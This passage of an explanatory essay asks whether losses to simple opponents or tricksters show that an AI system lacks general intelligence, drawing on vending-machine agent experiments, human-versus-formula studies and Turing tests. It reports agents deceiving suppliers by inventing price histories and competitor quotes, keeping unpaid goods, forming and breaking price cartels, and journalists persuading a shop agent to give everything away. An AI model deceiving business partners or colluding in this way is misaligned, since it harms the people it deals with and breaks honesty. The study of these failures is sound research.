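| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 |

Small differences between the models' balances mean nothing, since the leaderboard gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5. All of these models made a healthy profit in a market that contained cheats. It is less clear whether they are hard to fool, because the balance depends on everything a model does. A model that never fell for a bad offer but set its prices poorly could finish behind one that was fooled more often. Andon Labs attributes the best results to steady work throughout the year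 and to finding goods at good prices, which depends only partly on spotting dishonest suppliers.

In another version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, so each model's rivals are frontier models that respond to what it does. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them all $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

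A simple calculation shows why the trick is profitable. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest. If three machines all charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. A machine that charges a cent less sells all 90 and earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60. The trick works only if the rival believes the agreement, so Sol's plan depended on anticipating what Opus would do, which means Sol outwitted Opus by the definition used earlier.

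Opus then matched the price of $2.14, and Sol complained to the simulation's management, asking it to fine or disqualify Opus. Opus soon learned to break truces itself. Novak (2026), in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, reports that across all the runs Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi one. Although a rival had fooled it, Opus 5 made the most money of the three, and scammers could not get any out of it. It also changed its behaviour after a single loss, which is much better than Claudius managed with its discounts.

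By September the newest models had stopped forming cartels, but they still deceived their suppliers. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had agreed to, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. The three models played four games against each other. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

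### When AI persuades people

AI also wins some contests against people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters did, and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers.

Someone who donates after a good argument has not necessarily been fooled. The result still matters for premise 4 of the argument from defeat, the claim that general intelligences do not lack the ability in question. If that ability is resistance to a skilled persuader, people have it only to a degree. Being good at persuading others is also different from being hard to persuade, so Claudius might have been good at selling even though it was easy to persuade.

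Forecasting requires a system to anticipate what governments, companies and voters will do. AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had previously won the forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead had been 20 points.

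These results make it hard to argue that AI systems are fooled because they cannot predict what people will do. But forecasters predict people who are not paying attention to them. Long watched how Claudius reacted and changed her story until it worked, which makes her more like the hider in the guessing game who has figured out the guesser's method.

### Four explanations of being fooled

Claudius may have given in because it did not understand that people were deceiving it, because its training had made it too eager to please, because it forgot what had happened before, or because its opponents could keep trying. Only a lack of understanding would straightforwardly support premise 3, that a defeat reveals a missing ability. An experimenter could test each explanation by changing one thing at a time:

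| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of understanding | Show the whole conversation to another copy of the model, which has no shop to run, and ask whether anyone is lying | The copy does not notice the deception either |
| Training to be helpful | Train two copies differently, rewarding only one for turning down bad deals | That copy gives less away, though both are equally good at spotting lies |
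| No memory of earlier tricks | Try a trick that has already worked once, with and without a note about the first time | The trick fails when the agent has the note |
| Freedom to retry | Record how many attempts each trickster needs | First attempts rarely work, but somebody eventually succeeds |

The case of the forged minutes closely resembles the first experiment. Claudius correctly identified the minutes as a likely fraud but still lost, perhaps because it did not understand that a suspicion should hold until somebody supplies evidence against it. Seymour Cash asked for the right evidence, then gave in without getting it.

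The onion contract is harder to classify. Neither agent mentioned the law, but a language model has very probably seen it in training. If the model answers correctly when asked whether such contracts are legal, it had the knowledge and failed to apply it. This is a real weakness, though a checklist that makes the agent ask about legality before every unusual contract might fix it.

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, so that they ran the business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This fits the discounts well. It also explains how the same model could refuse dangerous requests but give way on prices, since developers train models to refuse such requests and to accommodate customers in most other matters.

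Claude Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well in the simulated shop, and Opus 4.8 did worse. Novak reports that Andon Labs attributes the decline to Anthropic having removed training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. If so, training strongly affects how a model deals with people who want to cheat it. But the two kinds of training were removed together, and the models presumably differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the decline came from Opus 4.8 being easier to fool.

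Training a model to be tougher also has drawbacks. Scammers could not trick Opus 5, but it refused refunds to customers and invented quotes from competitors when it bargained with suppliers. An agent that avoids being cheated by treating everyone as an opponent is not obviously more intelligent than Claudius.

Anthropic and Andon Labs offered a different explanation for the collapse in the newsroom. Claudius may have lost track of its goals and rules as messages filled its context window. Agents certainly forget things when nobody is deceiving them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. Vendo's muddled orders are probably the same kind of failure.

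Forgetting does not explain everything in the newsroom, though. Claudius gave in to Long after more than 140 messages, which would be expected if it had forgotten its instructions, but also if it remembered them perfectly and its tendency to please people gradually prevailed. Someone could test which explanation is right by putting 140 harmless messages before Long's final request. If Claudius still gave in, the length of the conversation would be the cause, whereas a refusal would mean that Long's persuasion had mattered.

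The changes in the second phase of Project Vend can't settle this either, because Anthropic made them all within a few months, in a working shop, without testing them separately. Better records should help an agent that forgets, stricter prompts should help one that is too agreeable, and a more capable model might help with either problem.

The number of attempts matters more than it might appear. Suppose an agent sees through 99% of tricks, and 70 journalists try five tricks each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 350 works is

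1 − 0.99³⁵⁰ ≈ 0.97

Even if the agent sees through 99.9% of them, the chance is about 30%. One success was enough to make everything in the shop free, so readers can learn little about how often the agent is fooled from a newspaper story about the one trick that worked. Real attempts are not independent, because a trickster learns from each failure, and an agent could also learn to be warier of a person who has already lied to it. Claudius's weights stayed fixed, like KataGo's, so it could become warier only through its notes and the messages still in its context window.

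The same four explanations apply when users talk a model past its safeguards.

None of these experiments put a human shopkeeper in the agent's place. A new employee who received more than 140 messages from an investigative reporter, and then official-looking board minutes, might well have given in too. But most employees could have called a board member or seen their manager in person, while Claudius could mostly just send messages, and its manager was another copy of the same model. A fair comparison would give a person and an agent the same shop, the same customers and the same ways of checking a story, and count how many attempts it took to fool each.

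## People who are beaten by simple formulas and programs

Engineers and psychologists have set people against very simple opponents since the 1950s, and people have often lost. Nobody has yet tested a human shopkeeper under the conditions Claudius faced, but these results bear on premise 4 of the argument from defeat, that general intelligences have the ability in question, because the premise is false for any ability that people lack.

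### Machines that play matching pennies

Matching pennies resembles the coin-guessing game described earlier. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Choosing at random is again safe, but most people try to outguess their opponent and fall into habits.

In the 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories built a machine out of relays (electrically operated switches) to exploit those habits. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) describe how it worked in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*. The machine tried to match the player's choice. It distinguished eight situations by three facts: whether it won the play before last, whether it then repeated its choice or switched, and whether it won the last play. For each situation it kept a counter that ran from −3 to 3. After each play it added one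 to that situation's counter if repeating would have won, and subtracted one if switching would have won. Because the counter could not go past these limits, a player's old habits soon stopped affecting the machine's choices.

The machine also recorded its last two results in each situation. If it had won both times, it followed the counter. If it had won once, it followed the counter with a probability of three in four, and if it had lost both times, it chose at random.

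*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that a machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people. That is only 53%, but flipping a fair coin 9,795 times would produce at least that many heads less than once in a billion attempts.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. It used the same eight situations, seen from the player's side, and stored only what the player did the last two times each one came up. Suppose a player loses, sticks with heads and loses again. If the player switched the last two times this situation came up, the machine predicts another switch. If the player switched once and stayed once, it chooses at random, as Shannon explained in a 1953 memo quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in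 1953* (2023).

The machine had 16 bits of memory, two for each of eight situations. With these, it "beat all comers", according to a South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone. In *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (Mother Jones, 2014), Poundstone mentions one exception, Shannon himself.

A player who knows the rule can win 75% of the time. In any one situation, the player repeats a response until the machine has recorded it twice in a row, then does the opposite and is certain to win. The next time that situation comes up, the machine chooses at random, and the player uses that play to set up another certain win. Half the plays are therefore certain wins and half are even bets. But the player has to keep track of eight situations at once, which few people can do in their heads.

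The engineers also connected the two machines and let them play several thousand games. Shannon's smaller machine won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues simulated both machines, Shannon's won by nearly the same margin over 100 plays.

A more recent program by Tian and colleagues did better against people, beating 27 of 30 volunteers. They assumed that a player reasons a certain number of steps ahead. At the lowest level, the player expects the opponent to repeat the last choice. At the next level, the player expects the opponent to be thinking that way, and so on. With only two choices, the fifth level gives the same move as the first, so the program considers only four. It estimates which level the player is using and how wins and losses change that level.

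### Programs that steer people's choices

The matching-pennies machines only had to predict people, whereas Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to influence them. Their method resembles the attack on KataGo. They first trained a neural network to imitate human choices, using records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They then froze this network, trained a second program to steer it, and tested that program on new people.

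In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares. If the chosen square paid, they saw a smiling face worth one cent. Before each choice, the program set which squares would pay. It was meant to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time.

The program did this mainly by timing the rewards. It rewarded the target early on, and once a person had settled on the target, it assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so the person never saw most of them. Favouring the square they had seen give rewards was hardly foolish of the participants, but the program could not have steered anyone who chose by tossing a coin.

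In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program could control only the timing of the rare shapes, and it had no information about the particular person. People still made an average of 11.7 errors when the program set the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In the third task, which involved trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it. The invested money tripled and went to a program, which decided how much to pay back. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained the program to maximise its own earnings, it paid back generously at first, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid random amounts.

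The tricks did not transfer well between kinds of learner. A program trained to steer people in the first task got a simple learning algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for a program trained on that algorithm. People also differ in how easily they are steered. In a later study of similar tasks, *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues found that 36% of people resisted steering, and that these people had shown almost no preference between the options beforehand.

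### Formulas against experts

The opponents in all of these games were designed to exploit people, but experts also lose to formulas that use no information about the experts. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained people's predictions with a statistical formula's, on outcomes such as success in education or whether a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly every study the formula did at least as well.

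Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula can beat people even when its weights are crude. A proper linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight chosen to fit past cases as closely as possible. An improper one sets the weights in a cruder way. For example, it might put every piece of information on a common scale and add them up. If a student's grades are one standard deviation above average, test scores half a standard deviation above and references half a standard deviation below, the total is 1.

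The table gives some of the correlations that Dawes reported between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless:

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula that imitates the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades of graduate students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
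| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The random weights had the right sign, so better grades always counted in a student's favour, but their sizes came from chance. They still beat the judges in all three cases.

The formula in the middle column uses only the judges' own knowledge. It estimates how much weight they tend to give each item and applies those weights every time. Since it does better than the judges, they must have lost some accuracy by applying their own method inconsistently.

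*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis), and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In most of the rest, the two were about equal.

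For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades. Many questions had three possible answers, such as "increase", "decrease" or "stay about the same". As a group, the experts barely matched a forecaster who gives every answer the same probability, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

People have the advantage when something happens that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man who goes to the cinema nearly every week will go this week too, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict otherwise. *Could Humans Outshine AI in Visual Data Analysis?* (2024) reports a similar result for people and statistical programs drawing conclusions from samples of data. The programs did better when the sample matched the truth. When the sample was moderately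 misleading, people did about as well as programs with some prior knowledge, and much better than a program that relied on the data alone.

### Axelrod's tournament

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of a tournament in which game theory experts had entered computer programs. Each pair of programs played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate in a round, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The simplest of the 14 entries, tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other program's last move. Axelrod held a second tournament with 62 entries, whose designers knew the results of the first, and tit for tat won again.

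Tit for tat won the tournament without outwitting any opponent, although its win looks like the clearest case of cleverness losing to simplicity. It can never score more than its opponent in a match. Against a program that always defects, it loses the first round and ties the rest, so it loses the match by 199 points to 204. It won the tournament because it earned 600 points in each match where both sides always cooperated, while more cunning programs fell into long runs of defection against each other.

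The result also depended on which programs entered. Axelrod found that a more forgiving rule, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. When somebody entered it in the second, it came 24th. The losing designers misjudged what the other entrants would do, and they had no chance to revise their programs between matches. So the tournament is weaker evidence about what people can learn than games that people play themselves.

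### The parity argument

The parity argument applies these results to premise 4. Simple methods outwit people at matching pennies and outperform them at prediction, yet people are general intelligences. A system can therefore lose to simple methods in these ways and still be a general intelligence.

These human defeats refute any version of premise 4 that says a general intelligence never loses to a simple method. They do not show that any particular machine is general, and the comparison with people works only if the machine's defeat is of the same kind as theirs, so most replies try to find a difference between the two.

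One reply is that people notice when they are losing and change what they do. Brockbank and Vul (2021) tested this in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*. Students played 300 rounds against one of eight programs, each looking for a different habit in the student's moves. The two simplest programs each kept only three counts. One counted how often the student repeated a move, switched to the move that beats it, or switched to the move that loses to it. Of the 47 students who played these two programs, 39 finished ahead, which they could do only by working out how to exploit the program.

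The most complex programs kept 27 counts, one for each combination of two recent events and a possible next move. Only 8 of 46 students tied or won against the two most successful of these programs. The students reported trying equally hard whichever program they faced, so discouragement probably does not explain the difference. People can break simple habits under pressure, but many kept losing to a slightly more complicated program for all 300 rounds.

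Machines can notice patterns too, sometimes sooner than people do. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had language models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against the same programs that 411 people had faced in an earlier study, using prompts based on the instructions those people had received. Against opponents that followed a fixed pattern, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the pattern sooner. A smaller open model did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. People and models all failed against the most complicated fixed pattern and had trouble with opponents that adapted to them.

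The models could adapt within a game using only their context window. KataGo had nothing comparable, which is why the reply works against KataGo but not against these models. Experts who lose to formulas may not notice, because a clinician who makes a poor prediction often learns the outcome years later or never.

### Whether human failures are more confined

A critic may also say that people fail only at unimportant tasks, while a machine's failures may be basic. Being slightly predictable at a children's game does people little harm, but a system that cannot keep track of a chessboard may lack an ability it needs for many other tasks.

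The size of the defeats gives this reply some support. Hagelbarger's machine won 53% of its plays, and the formulas in Grove and colleagues' review were about 10% more accurate than experts. By contrast, Pelrine beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games. Likewise, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that slight changes made to images to cause misclassification sway people as well as machines, but affect machines far more.

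However, people's failures in prediction occur across medicine, education and politics, and they involve a fairly basic skill, combining several pieces of information into one judgement. If a new AI system had produced the judges' column in Dawes's table, critics would probably have said that it could not weigh evidence. Nobody says this about people, because so much else that they do shows that they can. A machine should be judged the same way. A single defeat doesn't show how it does at related tasks, so it can't show whether the failure is a narrow one.

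### Who designed the winning method

Another reply is that the simple methods owe their success to people. Shannon built the machine, and somebody had to decide which facts about a student should go into the formula. Dawes agreed that experts deserve part of the credit for the formula's success, because he thought they are much better at choosing which information to use than at combining it.

Humanity as a whole can reply that it invented the formulas that beat people, but a clinician who loses to a formula usually did not write it and is still a general intelligence. The reply applies equally to machines, since people designed the graph search that beat a language model at the preview games of ARC-AGI-3. If inventing a simple method that beats unaided judgement is a sign of generality, a critic should check whether the machine can invent one. GPT-6 Astra did so when it wrote its own maze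 solver.

### Performance, competence and fair comparisons

Several of these disputes depend on the difference between performance and competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance doesn't always reflect competence, since a student may pass by cheating without knowing the material, or know it and fail because of nerves.

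*Just aware enough* (2026) recounts the psychologist Chaz Firestone's 2020 argument that comparisons between people and machines must allow for the constraints under which each performs. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily suspect that a language model's good score hides a lack of competence, but seldom that a bad score hides competence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has criticised the related habit of measuring other minds against an inflated picture of how well people do. Critics risk both errors when they treat a machine's defeat as proof that it lacks an ability, but a person's defeat as a lapse.

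Millière and Rathkopf give an example of how much this can matter. In sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, a verb may have to agree with a noun many words earlier. In an early comparison, people handled these sentences better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had been given.

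A fair comparison would therefore give people and machines the same instructions, practice and feedback. In one experiment that Brockbank and Vul describe, people repeatedly saw statistics on how random their choices were, and they eventually produced sequences that were as random as a computer's by those measures. People who fail to be random without feedback may be able to learn with it, and a critic who gives a person that chance should also give it to a machine.

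Pay and motivation can affect human scores. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people's scores on an earlier ARC puzzle test, cautions that its averages show how an internet worker typically does at a given rate of pay. Different pay or time limits might have changed the result. Human scores, too, measure performance under particular conditions, so a model that beats the average has not necessarily exceeded what people can do.

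The number of attempts is harder to equalise, because an attacker can practise repeatedly on a frozen copy of KataGo but cannot reset a person's memory. Dezfouli and colleagues came close to equalising it by building an imitation of human players and training an attacker against it for at least a hundred thousand steps. The imitation was imperfect, but the attacker could still steer real people. An attacker trained on an exact copy of a person might do much better.

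### A version of premise 4 that survives

Premise 4 is false if it means that general intelligences do not lose to simple methods. It is also false if it means that they always work out for themselves why they are losing, since the students who lost to the 27-count programs did not. The premise is more plausible if it means only that a general intelligence can apply a simple remedy for a defeat, and stop losing in that way, when someone explains the remedy and provides the means to use it.

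Almost everyone meets this condition in the cases above. A person who keeps losing at matching pennies can toss a coin, and a clinician can add up the numbers. The condition does not require a chess champion to beat a computer, because the weaker player has no simple remedy.

People often choose not to use a formula that beats them, even when they could. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched a formula make mistakes tended to prefer their own forecasts, even when they had seen the formula do better. A test of whether a machine can adopt a better method has to allow for the same possibility, perhaps by clearly rewarding the machine for winning or by asking it to use the better method in a trial where nothing else is at stake.

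KataGo fails this version of the premise, since nobody can explain rings of stones to it. Claudius is a harder case. It agreed with an employee to stop offering discounts, but soon resumed them. If it had a reminder in its notes and still gave the discounts, that would count against its generality much more than the original mistake did. If it had lost the conversation from its context window, the fair test would be to give it a reminder and see whether it kept to its decision.

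## Opponents in tests and forecasts of general AI

Forecasters of AGI have to choose a test for it, and the choice can move the date by decades. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) contrasts two forecasts from 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicted "AGI 2027" without defining the term. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, defined AGI as outdoing the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The panel's median date was 2050.

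Neither of these forecasts mentions opponents. Several well-known tests of machine intelligence do include one, starting with the oldest.

### Turing's interrogator

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) describes how an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and must say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place and pretends to be human. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before, so the machine's benchmark is how often men pass for women.

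One game can stand in for a long list of tasks because the interrogator and the machine have opposing goals. A fixed questionnaire covers only what its writers thought of, and a developer can prepare for it. An interrogator trying to expose the machine can ask for arithmetic, then a joke, then return to something it said ten minutes ago, and keep pressing wherever it seems weakest. A machine that passes such questioning is probably competent at most of what a written conversation can test.

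The reasoning fails if the interrogator is too forgiving. In 2014, the organisers of an event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have led judges to excuse its poor answers. The organisers also mistook for a pass mark Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

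### Short conversations and long ones

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each judge chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then pick the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it played a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and 36% of the time without that persona. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives a figure of 56% for Meta's Llama 3.1.

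A score of 73% is odd because, as *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out, a machine's best possible score should be 50%. Judges who cannot tell the machine from a person can only guess. Judges who are wrong 73% of the time have noticed a real difference but misread it. With feedback after every game, they might have learned to choose the partner who seemed less human, which would have made them right 73% of the time.

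Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and got nearly the opposite result. After an average of about 14 minutes, 36 of 37 judges identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. Only 16 of 37 judges were right in the version with a man and a woman, so the model failed badly by Turing's own standard, which compares how often judges are wrong in the two versions.

Time alone does not explain the difference. Within this experiment, longer games were no more likely to end in a correct answer. Temtsin and colleagues report that Jones and Bergen repeated their study with 15-minute games, and that judges still picked GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and it was prompted to write formally, in no more than two sentences. It also had to pose as a student at the judges' university, so they could ask it about the campus.

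Neither experiment used expert judges. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists and philosophers because Turing had said in 1952 that the judge "should not be expert" about machines. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a proposal to do the opposite, using a first round to find the people who are best at spotting machines and then testing programs only against them. It is unclear how much expertise helps. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which experienced judges did better, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who knew about language models.

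To illustrate how a test's length and the judge's expertise could matter, suppose each question from an ordinary judge has a 2% chance of exposing the machine, and each question from an expert has a 10% chance. After ten questions, the ordinary judge has an 18% chance of having exposed it and the expert a 65% chance. After a hundred, the figures are 87% and over 99.9%. Given two hours to ask that many questions, an ordinary judge would therefore expose the machine in most of the cases where an expert would. A long conversation also tests whether the machine stays consistent, which is hard to test in five minutes.

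### Two Metaculus questions

On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 people have estimated when the first general AI system will appear. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, reproduces its four criteria. A single system must be able to:

1. pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to favour the human participants and unmask the machine;
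2. assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, given a suitable robot body and instructions written for people;
3. answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a large set of exam questions, and 90% on average;
4. solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A public demonstration of all four criteria settles the question, as does a majority vote of a small committee or a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. A developer's announcement of "AGI" does not settle it by itself.

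A second question, about "weakly general" AI, also has four criteria. One is a Turing test of the standard once required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. A program had to fool half the judges to win the medal, and none ever did. The other three concern ambiguous pronouns, school mathematics and an old Atari game. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an adversary. According to Blockchain News, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that leading models had already met several of the question's benchmarks.

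Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026. The earlier forecasts below are from October 2025, when the median for the original Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), was October 2033.

| Question | Median, October 2025 | Median, second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | 15 August 2027 | 3 September 2027 |
| First general AI | October 2033 | 8 November 2030 |

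The forecast date for general AI moved almost three years closer, while the date for weakly general AI moved 19 days later, even though models improved greatly in between. GPT-4.5 had already fooled more than half of its judges in five minutes, so forecasters may well be waiting for a suitable Turing test rather than for a better model. If so, the median for weakly general AI partly reflects when they expect someone to run that test.

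### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules of the wager. Three judges each interview a computer and three people by text message for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. Every candidate may invent a life story. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A committee with one member from each side picks the judges, who need not be experts.

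In October 2025, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet. Forecasters were less confident about a similar test whose judges know how current AI systems work and where they fail. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of 10 May 2029, and its range implied a 50% to 75% chance of a pass by the end of that year. This test's ranking rule is more lenient than the bet's, since only half the judges have to rank the machine as more human than a fifth of the people. The judges' expertise is therefore a likely reason for the lower forecast, although fewer people answered this question and they may have been more cautious.

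These rules also do not fix the number of attempts. For Metaculus's general AI question, one successful Turing test is enough, even though the criterion includes the word "reliably". Kurzweil's rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. A machine with a 10% chance of passing each test has about a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. Repeated attempts would therefore help the machine, as they helped the journalists who wanted free goods from Claudius.

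### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, closed with a line about the "AGI era," but he also spoke more cautiously. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggesting that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. In another interview Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived."

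Neither man named a definition or a test, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed a few days later. The paper, by the AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with tests proposed over the decades, from Turing's game to one in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra had scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on a test of using a computer, but only 41.4% on a test of automating work. The only evidence the society could cite for Turing's game came from earlier GPT models.

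The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. OpenAI had just published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. Likewise, a critic cannot combine one model's loss at chess with another's gullibility and conclude that a single system has both faults.

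Gary Marcus answered Huang with ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. They include following the plot of an unseen film, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus and Brundage said that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Hardly anyone could do eight of them, so a system that fails this test could still be general. None of the tasks involves an opponent looking for the system's weaknesses.

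A definition of AGI can also be too easy to meet. The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, having earlier predicted that a first stage, "competent AGI", would arrive between 2026 and 2030. Forrester defines competent AGI as a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which describes a fairly narrow system.

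Others think general AI arrived years earlier. Musser recalls a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already general. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. The four academics who wrote in *Nature* in February 2026 took a similar view of later models and argued that a general intelligence does not have to be perfect, since no person is. On either view, a system that is occasionally outwitted can still count as a general intelligence.

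Two veterans of AGI research disagreed, for reasons other than the models being outwitted. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet, and would learn better from far less reading than people do. Ben Goertzel found that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he could not do, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach's objection is about how efficiently a system learns, which was also Chollet's standard. Goertzel's objection is hard to turn into a test, and many people who plainly have general intelligence could also do nothing that he could not.

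In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says there will probably "never be a single test" for AGI because of the word "general". That seems right, but a forecaster still has to decide whether one of the tests should include an opponent.

### Reasons to require success against opponents

An opponent can expose shortcuts that ordinary tests miss. Ordinary games gave almost no sign that KataGo misjudged rings of stones, and only an attacker trained to beat it exposed the flaw. Similarly, a known set of questions may not expose the shortcuts of a system that has learned to do well on them. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the judge can set any task without revealing it in advance, and argues that this measures generality better than a fixed set of tasks.

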